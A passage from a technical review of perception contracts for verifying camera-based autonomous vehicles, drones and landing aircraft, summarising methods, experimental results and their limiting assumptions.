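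They learn a separate tree for each region of the state space. A learning algorithm builds a tree that accepts all of the network's harmless readings in that region, which serve as positive examples. Gurobi then searches for a ground truth and estimate pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a negative example and the algorithm builds a new tree. For the lane-keeping car, this took 6 to 31 rounds per region on average, depending on the set-up.

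One published tree covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane centre and point 6° to 9° towards it. Its main branch accepts an estimate if the heading is wrong by no more than 0.132 radians (7.6°) in the direction that makes the controller steer outwards, and the errors in d and ψ add up to less than 0.163. Unlike a disc, the branch sets no limit on errors in the opposite direction, which only turn the car more sharply towards the centre.

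The contracts also use the relaxed rule that lets V rise near the lane centre,

V′ ≤ max(V, ρ),

where V′ is the tracking error after the step. V therefore never exceeds the larger of ρ and its starting value. With ρ = 1.0, the learner found contracts for the following numbers of regions:

| Speed | What the tree can test | Regions with only harmless readings | Regions with some harmful readings |
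|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | Errors in d and ψ | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.8 m/s | True and estimated values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s | Errors in d and ψ | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s | True and estimated values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

Astorga and colleagues write that the trees using true and estimated values succeeded in all 30 harmless regions at constant speed too, but their table lists 26. For the crop-row robot, these trees succeeded in all 25 regions.

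The contracts also worked on new data. In 800 simulated 20-second drives, they correctly classified readings as harmless or harmful 99.9% of the time in the harmless regions, and 80% or 89% of the time in the others. On a separate test set drawn evenly from the state space, they scored about 96% in the regions with harmful readings, compared with 57% for AAPs. This comparison slightly favors the contracts, because their average can only include regions where the learner found one. They also take longer to compute, about 95 seconds per region compared with 5 for an AAP.

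The provable half of the guarantee is not always fully proved, because the solver Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns a "counterexample" that the tree already excludes. Astorga and colleagues check its counterexamples with a second solver, Z3. If Gurobi returns only false ones, they accept the contract but concede that it is technically unproved.

A better-shaped contract also cannot make LaneNet safe in regions where it produces harmful readings. The contract for such a region excludes those readings, so the network violates it. The contracts cover the same range of positions and headings as the 2022 grid, so they still don't cover a car that turns past 15°.

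#### Proofs from a model of the scene

Testing cannot rule out that an unsampled image produces a percept outside M. Proving that every percept lies inside M requires a mathematical model of the images, and several groups have built such models.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, start from a complete 3D model of the scene. They divide space into regions where the camera captures an identical image, so the perception system's output is constant within each region. They can then check that every path from a set of starting positions reaches its target without a collision. They tested the method on a simulated drone that follows a road.

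*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene with Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs that software can learn, in large numbers, from ordinary photographs. For a given range of camera positions and angles, its algorithm computes the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take. A network verifier could in principle use these limits to bound the percept, which would give an M that provably contains the network's output.

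The limits are correct but loose. For a toy bulldozer seen from camera positions that vary by 10 cm, the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower limits was 0.85, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Random sampling over the same positions gave a gap of only 0.31. Computing the limits took 45 minutes for an 80 × 80 pixel image, and LaneNet's input has about 20 times as many pixels. Li and colleagues leave verifying a whole control loop to future work.

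These proofs replace an assumption about percepts with one about the scene. Habeeb and colleagues need the 3D model to be exact. Abstract rendering allows some variation, such as trees that shift by up to a metre or change colour, but the bounds it computes apply to images rendered from the splats, and a real camera may record something else. The geometric method of Estornell, Jung and Everett depends on how well its mapping from states to images matches the real camera's images. Such assumptions are more plausible for one runway, which engineers can survey, than for every road a car might use.

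### Environments that nobody tested

Hsieh and colleagues chose the range of environments before they built M, so a low precision score shows that something is wrong but not which conditions cause it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for the conditions in which a system is safe. DaRePC reverses the order of the 2022 method by first sizing M to fit the network's readings and then checking safety.

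The user first chooses what share of percepts the contract should contain, for example 90%. DaRePC samples images from the whole range of environments and fits the centre of M by regression. It fits the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that lies above a chosen fraction of the data points. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the controller received any percept in M, and there are three possible outcomes:

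- If the reachable states always meet the safety requirement, DaRePC returns the contract and the range of environments.
- If at some moment they all violate it, DaRePC returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
- If only some violate it, DaRePC splits up the starting states, discards environments where the percepts are far from the truth, and fits M again.

Li and colleagues contrast this with work by Pasareanu and coauthors, who derive the weakest condition on perception that would keep a system safe. That condition depends only on the rest of the system, so it is the same for every network.

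#### Landing and drone racing

The first test used a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and conventional geometry calculates the aircraft's position and heading from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way down. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions in which the reachable states stayed inside the boxes. The contract contained 92.4% of the 40,000 sampled percepts. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under these conditions, but failed in eight of ten landings under the discarded conditions.

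The safe set has an irregular shape that would be hard to guess. Dim ambient light was usually bad, but sunlight from certain angles compensated for it. With near-normal ambient light, the same sun angles caused glare that hid the runway points. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting positions, with altitudes of 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, DaRePC returned a counterexample. It identified specific states and conditions, and all 30 landings simulated from them failed.

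In the second test, a drone flew through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the group's laboratory, with varying fog and light. Perception was so sensitive here that Li and colleagues lowered the target from 90% to 70%. DaRePC found a safe range around clear, bright conditions after 23 refinements. The drone completed all 20 simulated flights within that range and failed 19 of 20 outside it.

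These simulations are better evidence than the formal result, which requires every percept to lie inside M, whereas a 70% target allows three in ten to fall outside. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one of the 30 safe landings left the computed reachable states. Their confidence calculation also has a weakness, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before the test images are drawn, but DaRePC tests the contract on the same images it used to fit it. The effect is probably small with tens of thousands of images and a simple fit. In the 30 landings, which produced new images, 98.6% of percepts fell inside M.

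The drone also does not fit the definition of M well, because its percept depends on the path flown as well as on the present state. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones. Li and colleagues handled this by sampling along the planned route, so a drone that strays from the route may have errors that the contract does not cover.

#### Lyapunov perception contracts

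In their 2025 paper on Lyapunov perception contracts, Li and colleagues extend the search from safety to stability, where the aircraft converges on its planned path. A Lyapunov function, V, is a measure of error that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. The new contract must contain the real percepts, and V must fall at some minimum rate for every percept in M whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, which corresponds to a position error of up to 3.6 m. V may rise inside this region, so the contract avoids the impossible requirement that produced the hole at the lane centre.

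The algorithm divides the state space into small cells and uses CROWN, a tool for bounding the output of neural networks and other functions, to check that V decreases in each cell. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and fits M again. It produces both a contract and an operating design domain. Li and colleagues found such domains for Gazebo simulator images with varying ambient light and sun angle, and for Google Earth views of two airports with varying light and snow.

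Google Earth brings the images closer to real airports, but the domain still has only two dimensions, light and snow, so it doesn't cover a dirty lens or a repainted runway. Li and colleagues also list shifts in conditions between testing and use as a limitation of DaRePC. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* criticizes guarantees of this type more broadly for relying on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution.

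### Ground truth on the road

M starts from the true state, but a moving car knows only the percept and needs the state. Astorga and colleagues propose contracts as runtime monitors, and one check takes only 0.003 seconds, but it requires extra sensors that measure the ground truth. Without them, the contract has to be inverted:

M⁻¹(z) = { x : z ∈ M(x) }.

M⁻¹(z) is the set of all states that could have produced the percept z under M. If M contains the real percepts, this set contains the true state.

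#### A real drone

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tried a version of this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. The drone found the pad with a camera and a printed marker similar to a QR code. A small neural network took the drone's state and the estimated position of the pad, and returned an ellipsoid meant to contain the true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad. It also penalised large ones, because otherwise the network could avoid misses by making every ellipsoid very large.

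If the ellipsoid fit in a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box, the drone landed. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a baseline that treated every measurement as accurate failed in nine. Part of this difference comes from the second measurement, which the baseline never took, so a drone that always measured twice would have been a more demanding comparison.

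The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the drone. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag by changing the camera's buffer from one frame to five, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. A contract learned from data can thus fail when one software setting changes, even if the room, the marker and the drone stay the same.

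#### Correcting a car's perception

Miao and colleagues applied the inverse, M⁻¹, to simulated cars that keep their lane and follow another vehicle. One network detects the vehicle ahead and LaneNet detects the lane. They learned M⁻¹ from 5,000 pairs of true states and percepts instead of calculating it from a contract. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries with the same percept give a set of possible states.

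At each step, their software picks the riskiest state in this set that lies within the invariant. It then gives the controller the percept a perfect sensor would report in that state. For example, if the car ahead might be 12 to 20 m away, the controller acts as if it were 12 m away.

The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the real networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the nine safe ones were those in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 failed scenarios (73%) safe and kept the other nine safe. On average, cars with the correction took 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception, so they did not stay safe simply by crawling or stopping. *Safe Autonomy*, Miao's 2024 master's thesis, had already reported the 73% figure.

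Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 failures and found true states outside the learned set, which violates the assumption behind their proof. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, many of the successful runs probably also included states outside the set, so such a state alone does not explain a crash.

The choice of controller also seems to matter. On the same tracks and in the same weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with the simplest steering controller, 12 of 15 with a version of the Stanley rule, and 6 of 15 with Pure Pursuit. But different controllers take the car through different states, so some of the gap may still come from perception.

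The proof also requires that any action that is safe in a riskier state be safe in a less risky one. This condition fits braking better than steering. If it is safe to brake hard for a car 12 m ahead, it is normally safe to brake hard for one 20 m ahead. But a hard right turn that keeps a car at the left edge of the lane from leaving it could push a car near the right edge out, even if the second car is slightly closer to the centre and so counts as less risky. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to meet the condition, but they do not prove that it holds.

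### The vehicle model and the ideal controller

Astorga and colleagues' main theorem requires a model that can reproduce every movement of the real vehicle. The bicycle model predicts exactly one next state for each speed and steering angle, while a real car's movement also depends on tyre grip, the slope of the road and the wind. Astorga and colleagues point out that a model could include limited skidding, but in their experiments they let only the speed vary, between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. Allowing for more uncertainty in the motion would leave less room for perception errors, so the contracts would shrink.

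The aircraft model in the work on Lyapunov contracts is also idealised. The controller sets the speed and rotation rates directly, and the equations leave out wind. A crosswind near the ground could therefore push the aircraft off its path even if every percept lay inside M.

The equations also assume that the controller acts instantly on an image of the current state. A real network needs time to process each image, and the car moves in the meantime. The drone experiment shows how much a few frames of delay can matter, but the lane-keeping proofs do not account for delay.

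All of this work also assumes that the controller is safe when perception is perfect. This is easy to check for the lane-keeping car. For the cruise-control cars, Miao and colleagues rely on the 54 safe runs with perfect perception and on an approximate calculation of the invariant. Neither proves that the controllers are safe from every state in the invariant.

Tests on real vehicles could expose errors in these assumptions, but they are scarce. The contract experiments with cars, the crop-row robot and landing aircraft used simulators or Google Earth images, and Li and colleagues left hardware tests of DaRePC to future work. The quadcopter did fly, but in a 6 × 6 × 3 m room where motion capture supplied its position, and it used conventional software to recognise a printed marker. If a car on a real road broke its invariant, engineers could use a log of true states and percepts to tell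 whether a percept had fallen outside M or the car had moved in a way the model did not predict.
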